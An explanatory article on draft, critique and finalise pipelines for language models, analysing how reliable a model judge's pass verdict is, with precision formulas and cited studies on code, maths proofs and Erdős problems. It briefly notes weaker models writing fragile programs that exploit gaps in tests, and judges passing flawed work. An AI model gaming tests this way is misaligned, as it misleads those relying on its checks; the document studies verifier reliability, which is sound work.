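# Critique and finalisation stages in language-model pipelines: how far a model's "pass" verdict can be relied on

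## How a draft, critique and finalise pipeline works

A draft, critique and finalise pipeline gets an answer from a language model in three requests. The model first drafts an answer, then lists the draft's faults and gives a verdict of pass or fail, and finally writes the version that goes to the user or the next piece of software. Engineers use these pipelines to produce research briefs, mathematical proofs, computer code and training text for other models. They are appealing because the checking needs a few more requests and no human reader, but its value depends on how often answers that pass are correct.

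A call is a single request in which a program sends the model some text, the prompt, and the model returns more text. The model has no text from earlier calls unless the program includes it in the new prompt, so much of a pipeline's design is deciding which text each call receives. The first call's answer, with its written reasoning, is the draft. The critic is the call that describes a draft's faults, and the judge is the call that returns the verdict; one call often does both. The gate is the rule that lets a draft through on a pass and sends it back or discards it on a fail. The finaliser is the later call that writes the released version.

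### One question through three calls

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes complete exchanges with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of that period, on grade-school word problems. In one problem, a host invites 16 friends to a party. A quarter of guests do not turn up, so she needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, at $2 a bag. The correct answer is $24, for 12 bags (16 × 0.75).

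The first call received the question and an instruction to explain the reasoning. Researchers call these written intermediate steps a chain of thought. Writing them before the final answer tends to help on problems with several steps and gives a later call something to check. This draft accounted for the four absent friends twice, first by subtracting them and then by multiplying the remaining 12 by 0.75, and arrived at nine bags and 18 dollars.

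The second call received the question, the draft and a new instruction, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The reply missed the draft's actual mistake and instead gave as the mistake its assumption of 0.75 bags per invited guest, which the question states. The reply's recalculation was still correct, at 12 bags and 24 dollars. The third call received everything so far plus a request to improve the answer, and it returned the critique almost word for word with 24 as the final figure.

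With the same three prompts, the model changed a correct answer of $75 for a month of yogurt to $37.50. On a sheep-counting problem, it began its review by apologising for a mistake, found none, and kept its correct answer of 260. These two examples don't show how often each outcome occurs. Over the full test set of 1,319 problems, GPT-3.5 scored 75.9% before the review and 75.1% after one round.

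That critic's prompt asked for problems but gave no option to pass the draft. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, printed a prompt that does ask for a verdict, on proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The prompt tells the model to grade every step without repairing any. The report must open with a one-sentence verdict and a list of findings, followed by a step-by-step log. For each finding, the model quotes the faulty passage and labels it either a critical error, which breaks the logic of the proof, or a justification gap, where the conclusion may hold but the argument for it is incomplete. An accurate report on the gift-bag draft would quote the line that multiplies 12 by 0.75, label it a critical error and fail the draft. The gate would then send the draft back with the report attached.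 If the report had found no errors, the gate would have passed the draft with its figure of 18 dollars.

| Call | Text it receives | Text it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Instructions, question | Any assessment of its answer |
| Critic and judge | Checking instructions, question, draft | The correct answer; whatever the drafting call worked out but left off the page |
| Finaliser | Instructions, question, draft, list of faults | The correct answer; notice of any fault that the critic missed |

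Pipelines differ in the details. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, wrote their version as formulas. Let $x$ be the question, $y_t$ the draft in round $t$, $fb_t$ the feedback on it, $p$ the instructions for each kind of call, $M$ the model, and $\|$ the joining of texts end to end:

$$fb_t = M(p_{fb} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{refine} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

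The revising call receives every earlier draft and every earlier critique. The critic receives only the question and the newest draft, so it cannot check whether that draft fixes the problems raised in earlier critiques.

### Where the pattern came from

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes an early version of this pipeline that produced training data. A model replied to prompts that invite harmful content, criticised each reply against a written principle drawn at random from a set of 16, and then rewrote the reply. The researchers ran four such rounds per prompt and trained a model on the rewritten replies from all of them. No step returned a pass or a fail. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the rewritten replies were generally less harmful than the originals. For large models, skipping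 the critique and asking directly for a rewrite worked nearly as well.

Self-Refine (March 2023) added a rule that ends the loop when the feedback signals that no more work is needed, or after four rounds at most. Madaan and colleagues tested it on seven tasks and found uneven gains. GPT-4's dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6% in preference tests, but its mathematics score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. They attributed the weak mathematics result to the critic, which could not detect whether a draft contained an error; ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source indicated that the current answer was wrong, the gain in mathematics rose above five points.

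*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), published the same month, separated the roles further. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third call writes a short reflection on what went wrong for the actor to use on its next try. The loop runs until the evaluator accepts an attempt. Depending on the task, the evaluator used a model's opinion, a comparison with the known answer, a hand-written rule or, for programming, unit tests (short checks that run the code on sample inputs) that the model had written itself.

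Researchers developed model judges alongside this work as a cheap substitute for human raters. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4's preferences between chat answers matched those of humans more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched one another. This is a strong result, but it concerns preference rather than correctness. On ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. The count fell to 6 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning first, and to 3 when the judge had a reference solution.

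By the end of 2024 engineers had a standard name for the loop, "evaluator-optimizer". Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024) gives code for it and recommends it where the evaluation criteria are clear and feedback demonstrably improves the output. In *Building effective agents*, the software developer Simon Willison welcomed having names for this and similar patterns because they made the patterns easier to reason about. The cloud provider Amazon Web Services describes the same loop in *Workflow for evaluators and reflect-refine loops*. In 2026 Anthropic built the loop into a product. The developer writes a rubric and a separate grader checks the work against it, as *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes.

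### Design choices

One model can fill every role, as in Self-Refine and the Olympiad pipeline, or different models can check each other. In *EdgeJury* (Kumar, 2026), four small models answer a question and then review all four answers, labelled A to D. A "chairman" call receives the answers and reviews and writes a merged answer. The hope is that models from different families make mistakes on different questions. EdgeJury scored 76.2% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, compared with 62.8% for a single model. Kumar acknowledges that the method offers no protection against misconceptions that all four models share.

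The critique can continue the conversation in which the model wrote the draft, or start in a fresh context with the draft supplied as text. Bai et al. and Huang et al. continued the conversation. The 2026 product runs the grader in a separate context window (the text a model can draw on in one call). According to its documentation, Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, this is meant to keep the main agent's choices from influencing the grader, which is a design rationale rather than a measured result.

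A related choice is how much of the reasoning to show the judge. A judge that sees only the answer can only compare it with one of its own. Seeing the steps lets it check the reasoning line by line, but a fluent chain of reasoning can also mislead it. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 solved an elementary problem when asked separately, but misjudged it when the prompt included other models' answers. Anthropic's *Outcomes*, a worked example with a cited research brief, withholds the writer's reasoning from the grader. The judge in the Olympiad pipeline must see the reasoning because the reasoning is the product. Even there, the solver is instructed to leave commentary and failed attempts out of the detailed proof, so the judge sees a cleaned-up argument that doesn't show where the solver struggled.

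A judge can return pass or fail directly, or it can return a score, which becomes a verdict only once someone sets a cut-off. A lower cut-off lets through more good drafts and more bad ones. Zheng and colleagues warn that absolute scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes, so a cut-off that suits one model may not suit its successor. EdgeJury's last step instead labels individual claims in the merged answer as consistent, uncertain or contradicted, and leaves the answer unchanged.

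The last choice is whether to run a single round or a loop. A loop gives the pipeline more chances to repair an error, but because it ends at the first pass, it also gives a wrong draft more chances to be accepted. Huang and Yang guard against this by running the judge five times on a candidate solution and accepting it only if it passes every time. With each of three models, their pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad, where the same models had scored between 21% and 38% when they picked their own best attempt out of 32. This comparison measures the whole pipeline, including the extra computation spent on drafting and revising, rather than the judge alone. Huang and Yang's impression is that the judge seldom misses a critical error, but they did not measure how often it does.

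### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Measuring a judge takes a set of drafts whose correctness someone has established independently. Suppose there are 100 of them, with these invented results:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong drafts | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| All drafts | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The base rate, *a*, describes the drafting call. It is the share of drafts that are correct before any checking (70 of 100, or 70%). The true-pass rate, *T*, is the share of correct drafts that the judge passes (63 of 70, or 90%). The false-pass rate, *F*, is the share of wrong drafts that the judge passes (12 of 30, or 40%). *T* and *F* describe the judge only on drafts like these, and both can change if the questions are harder or the errors subtler.

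The user of an answer most wants to know the precision of a pass, which is the share of passed drafts that are correct. None of the three figures above measures this. Here it is 63 of 75, or 84%. The remaining 16% of passes are wrong, which is easy to confuse with the false-pass rate of 40% because both count the same 12 drafts. The names used in published tables do not always distinguish the two. The "false positive" column in Shinn and colleagues gives the share of passed programs that are wrong, so it corresponds to the 16%, not the 40%.

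The Self-Refine figures give a rough lower bound on *F* for one real judge. ChatGPT's first drafts solved 74.8% of the mathematics problems, so about 25 in 100 were wrong, but its feedback raised a fault in only about 6 in 100. Even if all 6 of those drafts were wrong, the other 19 wrong drafts passed. *F* was therefore at least 76%, if the 94% figure covers the whole problem set. This is weak evidence about current judges, because it comes from a 2023 model checking its own arithmetic with a 2023 prompt, but it shows that a loop can run as designed and filter out almost nothing.

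### Three uses of a pass

The simplest use of a pass verdict is to release an answer. A false pass then gives a wrong answer to a reader who may not check it again because it has already been checked. For a research brief, Anthropic lists faults such as thin coverage of a topic, a quotation that no longer matches its source, and a citation to a press release where the original filing was available. None of these is visible on a quick read. A false fail does much less harm, usually just adding another round of computation.

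Shinn and colleagues prefer false fails to false passes in their code-writing loop. After a false fail, the model may work out that the test was wrong and keep the program, whereas a false pass ends the loop and submits a broken program. Their results on two sets of Python problems show the harm false passes do. On HumanEval, 1.4% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and the loop raised accuracy from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, 16.3% were wrong, and the loop reached 77%, three points below GPT-4 writing each program once. In a working codebase, a false pass can also cause problems in later code that builds on the broken program.

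A pass can also admit text to a training set. *Re-ReST* (2024) trains a language agent on its own outputs and on attempts by a second model, the reflector, to improve them. Text passed in error becomes an example for the next model to imitate, and the error can reappear in answers to new questions. This is hard to reverse, because deleting the text does not undo the training. The volume of text also makes reading all of it impractical. Bai and colleagues, for example, generated four rewrites for each of 182,831 prompts, or about 731,000 texts. If a gate passed that many and one in a hundred were wrong, the next model would train on about 7,300 bad examples.

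## What a pass verdict is worth

Three numbers fix the precision of a pass: the base rate *a*, the true-pass rate *T* and the false-pass rate *F*. Out of *N* drafts, the judge passes *aTN* correct ones and (1 − *a*)*FN* wrong ones. Dividing the correct passes by all the passes cancels *N*:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{aT}{aT + (1-a)F}$$

The 100 invented drafts above, with *a* = 0.7, *T* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.4, give 0.63 / 0.75, or 84% again.

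The same relation is simpler in odds, the ratio of right drafts to wrong ones. Before any verdict the odds are *a* to 1 − *a*. Among passed drafts they are *aT* to (1 − *a*)*F*, so

$$\text{odds after a pass} = \frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{T}{F}$$

A pass therefore multiplies the odds that a draft is right by *T*/*F*. If *T* equals *F*, the factor is 1 and the verdict carries no information, even if the judge passes 99% of correct drafts.

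*Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, AICET's study of 14 models judging feedback on student programs, provides a realistic pair of rates, with a true-pass rate above 96% and a false-pass rate above 75%. With *T* = 0.96 and *F* = 0.75, the factor *T*/*F* is 1.28. The table shows its effect on 1,000 drafts at three base rates.

| Base rate | Correct drafts passed | Wrong drafts passed | Precision of a pass |
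|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 864 of 900 | 75 of 100 | 92% |
| 50% | 480 of 500 | 375 of 500 | 56% |
| 10% | 96 of 100 | 675 of 900 | 12% |

The judge is equally good in all three rows. After a pass, odds of 9 to 1 become about 11.5 to 1, even odds become 1.28 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become roughly 1 to 7. A user who knows only that the judge passed an output can't tell which row applies.

Lowering *F* can improve the verdict far more than raising *T*. Raising *T* from 0.96 to 1 lifts the factor only from 1.28 to 1.33, whereas halving *F* doubles it. For a pass to be 90% reliable when a tenth of the drafts are right, it has to raise the odds that a draft is right from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. With *T* at 0.96, that requires an *F* of about 0.012. When half the drafts are right, an *F* of about 0.11 is enough for the same reliability.

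Some judges come much closer to this than others. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, cites a language-model verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. It also cites AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematical answers, which accepts only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejects 39.2% of correct ones. The next table assumes that the first verifier passes 33.6% of wrong answers and rejects 16.2% of correct ones.

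| Judge | *T* | *F* | *T*/*F* | Precision at *a* = 90% | at 50% | at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge from the first table | 0.96 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 92% | 56% | 12% |
| Verifier on MATH-500 | 0.838 | 0.336 | 2.5 | 96% | 71% | 22% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.608 | 0.020 | 30 | over 99% | 97% | 77% |

AceMath-7B-RM had a low *F* on wrong answers that researchers made by corrupting text, but it may do worse on mistakes that a model makes naturally. It is also so strict that, at a base rate of 10%, it passes only about one draft in 13, so the pipeline has to write many more drafts.

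Both tables hold *T* and *F* fixed as the base rate changes, which makes the judge look better than it is when the base rate is low. Drafts are often wrong because the questions are hard, and the judge may struggle with those questions too. According to *Checking the Checkers*, general-purpose models lose about 20 points of judging accuracy on hard items, and the best systems lose about 8. Rates from an easy test set can therefore overstate the value of a pass on difficult work, because both *a* and the judge's accuracy may be lower there.

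### Accuracy and agreement

Developers often describe a judge by its accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are right, which is *aT* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *F*). At a base rate of 90%, the lenient judge gives 864 correct passes and 25 correct fails per 1,000 drafts, for an accuracy of 88.9%. Passing every draft without a judge would be right 900 times, for an accuracy of 90%. This judge is less accurate than passing everything whenever more than about 86% of drafts are correct.

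The judge's accuracy of 88.9% is lower than the 90% it would get by passing every draft, because it rejects 36 correct drafts and only 25 wrong ones. A rejected draft is therefore more likely to be right than wrong. A pass still carries a little information, since 92% of passed drafts are correct, compared with 90% of all drafts. But 88.9% looks like a strong result, and a reader can't tell from it that the judge passes three-quarters of the wrong drafts.

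Agreement with human graders has the same weakness, because it is the same calculation with the graders' labels treated as the truth. AICET notes that invalid outputs are a small fraction of most real datasets, so a judge can approve nearly everything and still score well. Accuracy can also rank judges in the opposite order to the precision of their passes. At a base rate of 90%, the three judges in the second table have accuracies of 89%, 82% and 65%, listed from top to bottom, while their precision rises from 92% to over 99%.

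Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, propose a more useful single figure, which they call verifier gain. It is the precision of a pass minus the accuracy of the model that wrote the drafts. In the notation used here,

$$\text{gain} = \text{precision} - a = \frac{a(1-a)(T-F)}{aT+(1-a)F}$$

For the lenient judge, the gain is about 2 points at a base rate of 90%, 6 points at 50% and 2 points at 10%. It is smaller at the extremes because there are few wrong drafts to remove at 90% and few right drafts to keep at 10%. If *F* exceeds *T*, the gain is negative and users would do better without the judge.

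The largest gain a judge can achieve across all base rates is (√*L* − 1) / (√*L* + 1), where *L* = *T*/*F*. For the lenient judge this is 6.2 points, reached at a base rate of 47%, so no choice of drafting model or question set would raise its gain above that. The judge in the invented example, with *T* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.4, could add up to 20 points.

Verifier gain does not count the correct drafts that a judge rejects. A judge that passes one draft in a thousand can have a high gain and still be impractical, because the pipeline must generate a thousand drafts, on average, for each one that passes.

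### Drawing new drafts until one passes

A gate that discards a failed draft usually asks for another, and it is tempting to think that enough attempts will eventually produce a right answer. Suppose that every attempt at a question is a fresh draft with the same chance *a* of being correct. The chance that a draft passes is *s* = *aT* + (1 − *a*)*F*. The loop ends with a correct answer on attempt *k* if the first *k* − 1 drafts fail and the next is both correct and passed, which has probability (1 − *s*)^(*k*−1) × *aT*. Adding this up over *N* attempts gives

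$$S_N = \frac{aT}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^N\right]$$

The fraction in front is the precision of a pass, and the bracket is the chance that at least one of the *N* drafts passes. As *N* grows, the bracket approaches 1, so the chance of success rises towards the precision but never exceeds it. More attempts make the loop more likely to return a draft, but they don't change the chance that the returned draft is right.

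With the lenient judge and a base rate of 50%, the loop succeeds 48% of the time with one attempt allowed, 55% with two and 56% with three, and then stops improving. With a judge that had the same *T* but no false passes, the loop would succeed 73% of the time with two attempts, 86% with three and over 99% with ten.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using the HumanEval and MBPP programming problems. They used the original unit tests to decide which programs passed, then used much larger test suites for the same tasks to check which of those programs were correct. One wrong program that passed was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests missed this mistake because they contained only whole numbers.

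The researchers drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from each model. The less capable models' passing programs were more often wrong. For several of these models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than the share of tasks that GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, solved in a single try, so no amount of resampling could let them match GPT-4o.

The precision formula predicts much of the pattern from the number of wrong programs alone. If every model's wrong programs passed the tests at the same rate, passes would still be less reliable for the model that wrote more wrong programs. It may also be true, as Stroebl and colleagues suggest, that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests.

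They also found that the share of wrong programs among passes rose with the number of attempts, although each draft is independent of earlier ones. This happens because easy tasks pass early and leave the loop, so late passes come mostly from hard tasks, where few drafts are correct.

The effect can be calculated from the paper's simplified model, with values observed for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. In the simplified model, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. Drafts are correct 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program that passes on the first attempt is then right 84% of the time, compared with 58% for a pass on the second attempt and 42% for a pass on the third.

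Uneven difficulty also lowers the final limit. With unlimited attempts, the loop would be right on 96% of easy tasks and 37% of hard ones, or 72% overall, well below the 84% for first-attempt passes. Whenever *T* and *F* are the same for every question and *T* is larger than *F*, uneven difficulty makes the limit lower than the precision a developer would measure on first drafts.

Extra attempts can do harm when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. If releasing a wrong answer does *C* times as much harm as releasing a right one does good, a pass is worth acting on only when its precision exceeds *C* / (1 + *C*). In the simplified model, the loop should stop after two attempts when *C* = 1 and after one when *C* = 2, and it should not start when *C* = 10. On the real HumanEval data, Stroebl and colleagues found that at *C* = 4 the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models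 they plotted. Wrong passes rose steeply with further attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and they could not explain the difference.

These experiments used human-written tests that, by design, never rejected a correct program. A model judge rejects some correct outputs and passes some incorrect ones. The same algebra applies to a model judge, but the numbers measured in these experiments don't.

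Later theoretical work covers the cases between one attempt and infinitely many. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) allows *T*, *F* and the base rate to vary by task, and shows that false passes lower the loop's success rate by at most *N* times the average *F*, compared with a judge that never passes a wrong draft. With an *F* of 1%, the loss over five attempts is at most five points. A strict judge is therefore nearly as good as a perfect one when there are few attempts, and the ceiling matters only when there are more. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) adds the drafting model's coverage, which is roughly how well its samples cover the good answers, and shows how coverage and the judge's error rates together determine the shortfall from the best possible policy.

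The ceiling applies to a gate that accepts or rejects fresh drafts. A pipeline that sends the critique back to the drafting model may raise the base rate from one round to the next, in which case each round has its own precision. A system that scores all its drafts and releases the best-scoring one also needs a different calculation, because it compares drafts with one another.

### When passed drafts become training data

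If every passed draft goes into a training set, the share of wrong items in that set is one minus the precision:

$$\text{wrong share} = \frac{(1-a)F}{aT+(1-a)F}$$

Of the drafts that the lenient judge passes, 8% are wrong when 90% of all drafts are right, 44% when half are, and 88% when a tenth are. In the first case, a developer who filters 100,000 drafts keeps 86,400 correct ones and 7,500 wrong ones. The filter cuts the error rate from 10% to 8% and discards 3,600 correct drafts.

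The share of wrong items also depends on how the developer fills the set. In the simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, if Llama writes one draft per task and the developer keeps those that pass, 16% of the items are wrong. If Llama keeps writing drafts until every task has a passed answer, the share rises to 28%, because the additional items come mostly from hard tasks, where 63% of passed answers are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues therefore hypothesise that weak models with imperfect verifiers cannot produce data good enough to train competitive reasoning models, but they did not train any models to test this.

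*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) studies questions on which a model passes only after many attempts. Its formula divides the chance of a wrong pass, (1 − *a*)*F*, by the overall pass rate. When the pass rate falls towards *F* itself, nearly all the passes must be errors. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and only 2% of wrong ones:

| Drafts that pass | Wrong share of passes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2% |
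| 1 in 10 | 18% |
| 1 in 20 | 39% |
| 1 in 40 | 80% |
| 1 in 50 | 100% |

Human experts who re-examined passed solutions for that paper found the same trend, with a larger share wrong where the model had needed more attempts. When models did the same re-examination, they underestimated the errors. Hard questions are often the ones a developer most wants in a training set, so a filter that seems accurate on average can be least accurate on the most valuable data.

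### Screening 700 open Erdős problems

Open mathematical problems are an extreme case of a low base rate. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran Aletheia, a system built on Gemini models, on 700 conjectures from Thomas Bloom's public database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The database listed all 700 as open. A model verifier checked the candidate proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and passed 212 of them. Human evaluators then graded 200 of those.

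| Human grade | Proofs | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

The precision of a pass was 31.5% counting every valid proof of the problem's literal wording, and 6.5% counting only those that answered the intended question. The 50 proofs in the middle row show that checking reasoning line by line can miss this difference, because every step can be sound in a proof of an unhelpfully easy version of the problem.

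Low precision here does not prove that the verifier was poor. Nobody graded the candidates it rejected, so its *T* and *F* are unknown, but the counts set some bounds. If we leave out the 12 ungraded problems, treat each of the other 688 as a single draft, and assume in the verifier's favour that it rejected no correct proofs, then 63 of the 688 drafts (9%) were correct. The verifier also passed 137 of the 625 wrong drafts (22%). On these assumptions, a pass multiplied the odds of technical correctness by about 4.6, but more than two-thirds of the passed drafts were still wrong. If the verifier rejected some correct proofs, the factor was lower.

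The screening was still useful to the researchers because it narrowed 700 problems to 212 proofs, few enough for people to read, but it would have been a very poor basis for publishing those proofs unread.

The paper counts the 13 problems in the last row as addressed, but most of the solutions were not new. For some problems, Aletheia found a published solution that the database had missed. For others, it produced an argument that was already in the literature. The abstract lists five apparently new solutions and eight from existing literature. The detailed classification lists four and nine, and a revision in February 2026 moved problem 935 to the rediscoveries. Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open more because they were obscure than because they were difficult. They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a proof from its training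 data without attribution. For similar reasons, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *From Solvers to Research*, caution against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proving theorems.

The four new results also needed human repair, even though all four had passed the verifier. The proof for problem 652 had the right structure, but it cited a 1992 theorem that the researchers could not find and used the wrong exponents from a real 1998 theorem. The proof for problem 1051 had a minor error with inequalities. On problem 654, the model answered the question as the database worded it, then added a wrong answer to a harder version. On problem 1040, it settled the first of two questions and got the second wrong.

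A formal proof checker brings *F* close to zero, so a pass is reliable at any base rate. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) used one for *FrontierMath Erdős*, in which five models tried to solve 68 problems that Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty. Each proof had to satisfy Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, or about two, and the other four models solved none. If Astra's 68 attempts had instead gone to a judge that passes every correct proof and 22% of wrong ones, the judge would have passed 14 or 15 wrong proofs along with the two correct ones.

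Formal checking does not establish whether the formal statement matches the problem people care about. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier search over 353 formal statements of Erdős problems that settled nine of the statements. Those nine belonged to seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved.

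## Which errors a model critic finds and misses

The false-pass rate *F* in the precision formula is an average over every kind of mistake in the wrong drafts. A critic might catch nearly every arithmetic error and miss most misreadings of the question. Measured values of *F* range from zero to more than 75%, so a developer can't apply a value from a study without knowing what the critic was asked to do and which kinds of mistakes the drafts contained.

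### Verdict, location and explanation

A critic can judge whether a final answer is right, find the first wrong step, or explain the error in that step. A pass/fail gate needs only the verdict, but a call that revises the draft uses the error's location and explanation.

An example in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) shows that checking only a model's final answer can miss an error in its reasoning. Google's PaLM 2 had to put the words hypochlorite, ponderosa, phone and credulity in alphabetical order. Its second step correctly placed credulity first, hypochlorite next and the two words beginning with "p" last. Its fourth step dropped hypochlorite when merging the partial results, but its final step gave all four words in the right order.

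A model judging the answer should pass this draft, while one looking for the first mistake should name step four. The example also shows that written steps are an incomplete record of how a model reaches an answer. The last line contains a word that the previous line lacks, so the model must have drawn on something else, such as the question or the second step. A model can also recall an answer from its training text and then write steps that lead to it. A critic that checks the steps is therefore testing an argument for the answer, which may not be how the model reached it.

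On the logical-deduction task in that study, 255 of 300 drafts had wrong answers and 294 contained a mistake in the reasoning, so at least 39 of the 45 right answers came with a faulty step. Passing those 39 does no harm if the user wants only the answer. A judge that selects proofs or training text should fail them, because the reasoning will be used too.

### Finding the first wrong step

Tyen and colleagues investigated why models were poor at correcting their own reasoning. They collected 2,186 step-by-step drafts from PaLM 2 on five tasks, including word sorting, arithmetic and keeping track of objects as people swap them. On four of the tasks, at least three people without special expertise marked the first mistake in each draft, and they agreed almost perfectly. Tyen and colleagues then asked five models from OpenAI and Google to identify the step with the first mistake, or to say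 there was none.

GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% correct when a separate call asked for a yes or no on every step. It scored 43.4% when it wrote out its reasoning before judging each step, and 39.8% when it was given the whole draft at once. Across the models, more elaborate checking led to more objections to sound drafts. Tyen and colleagues suggest this is because every extra call is another chance to raise a false alarm. If a critic wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, and the flags are independent, a flawless draft of 12 steps passes 54% of the time (0.95¹²) and one of 25 steps 28%. Checking long drafts therefore requires a very low false-alarm rate per step.

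To test repair separately, the researchers told PaLM 2 where the first mistake was. The model wrote a different version of that step and continued from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, and made up to 11% of the right answers wrong. Restarting from a randomly chosen step corrected only 5% to 22%, so knowing the location helped, although most wrong answers stayed wrong even then.

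These results are now dated, and newer work on locating errors shows progress but also gaps. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model of 1.5 billion parameters to write a short critique after each step of its own mathematical reasoning. They scored its verdicts on final answers separately from its verdicts on steps. Across five sets of problems, it accepted 89.8% of its right answers and rejected 42.6% of its wrong ones, so *F* was about 57%. It rejected 60% of its wrong answers on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but only 22% on a set called Minerva.

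The critic scored 67.4% on individual steps, measured as the harmonic mean of the share of sound steps accepted and the share of faulty steps rejected (accepting everything would score zero). It beat seven models built to score reasoning steps, even though Xu and colleagues gave each of those models its best cut-off for each set. GPT-5-mini supplied the step labels because no human labels existed, so the score measures agreement with another model, which may miss some of the same errors.

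Locating an error is easier when each step leaves evidence outside the model's own text. *AndroidFlux* (2026), a study of agents that operate mobile phones, used Gemini Flash 3.0 to find the first mistake in each run. One call read the actions and screenshots, ten steps at a time, and proposed possible errors. A second call compared each proposal with the screen that followed. This check raised precision, the share of reported errors that were real, from 87.2% to 90.8%, and left recall, the share of real errors found, almost unchanged. The researchers favoured precision because a false report would spoil the experiments they planned to start from that step, whereas a missed error only left them with fewer cases.

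There is less evidence on proofs. Aletheia's verifier, for example, passed 137 flawed proofs for Erdős problems, but that count is of whole proofs, so it doesn't show which steps the verifier wrongly accepted.

### Explaining the fault

A critic can correctly reject a draft and still misdescribe its fault. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models to review short Python programs, with and without bugs. When a model rightly rejected a buggy program, they compared its explanation with the known fault. The explanations matched the bug's symptom in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the set of programs, but matched its cause in only 38% to 75%.

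In one case, a program counted the digits of a number by repeatedly shortening it, but its loop stopped at 12 instead of 0. The model correctly predicted that the program would give wrong outputs, but it blamed missing logic when the only fault was a wrong value in one condition. Faults where something was missing were the easiest to diagnose, and the model identified the cause in 81% of them. When a program contained unnecessary logic, 55% of the explanations gave the wrong cause.

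The symptom scores probably overstate the critics' ability, because Jin and Chen used only a few broad categories of symptom, such as incorrect output or a crash, and almost any complaint about a program implies incorrect output. A reviser needs the cause, and a critique that gives the wrong one can direct the repair at a correct line. GPT-3.5's critique of the gift-bag draft gave the wrong cause.

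### Invalid feedback that 14 models approved

The lenient judge's rates in the previous section came from a study by AICET at the National University of Singapore, described in full in *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). The study used 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Fourteen models each corrected the programs and wrote feedback for the students. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, about 6,000 items, and found 7.5% invalid. Roughly four-fifths of the invalid items made an incorrect suggestion, and the rest referred to code the student had not written.

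All 14 models then acted as judges. The prompt described the feedback as a teaching assistant's work that might be invalid. It included the corrected program, the test results for the student's version and a worked example. The judge had to list the student's mistakes, compare the two programs and analyse each item of feedback before classifying it as valid or invalid. The prompt was fairly careful, so the results can't be explained by judges answering without working through the problem.

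Most of the judges had the lenient rates already described, with *T* above 96% and *F* above 75%. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of the invalid items, the highest share of any judge, but passed only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share. In 1,000 items with the study's mix of valid and invalid feedback, it would catch 40 of the 75 invalid items and reject 150 valid ones. A lenient judge with *T* of 96% and *F* of 75% would catch 19 and reject 37. Gemini's *T*/*F* of 1.8 is higher than the lenient judge's 1.28, but a pass from Gemini still adds little confidence that the feedback is valid.

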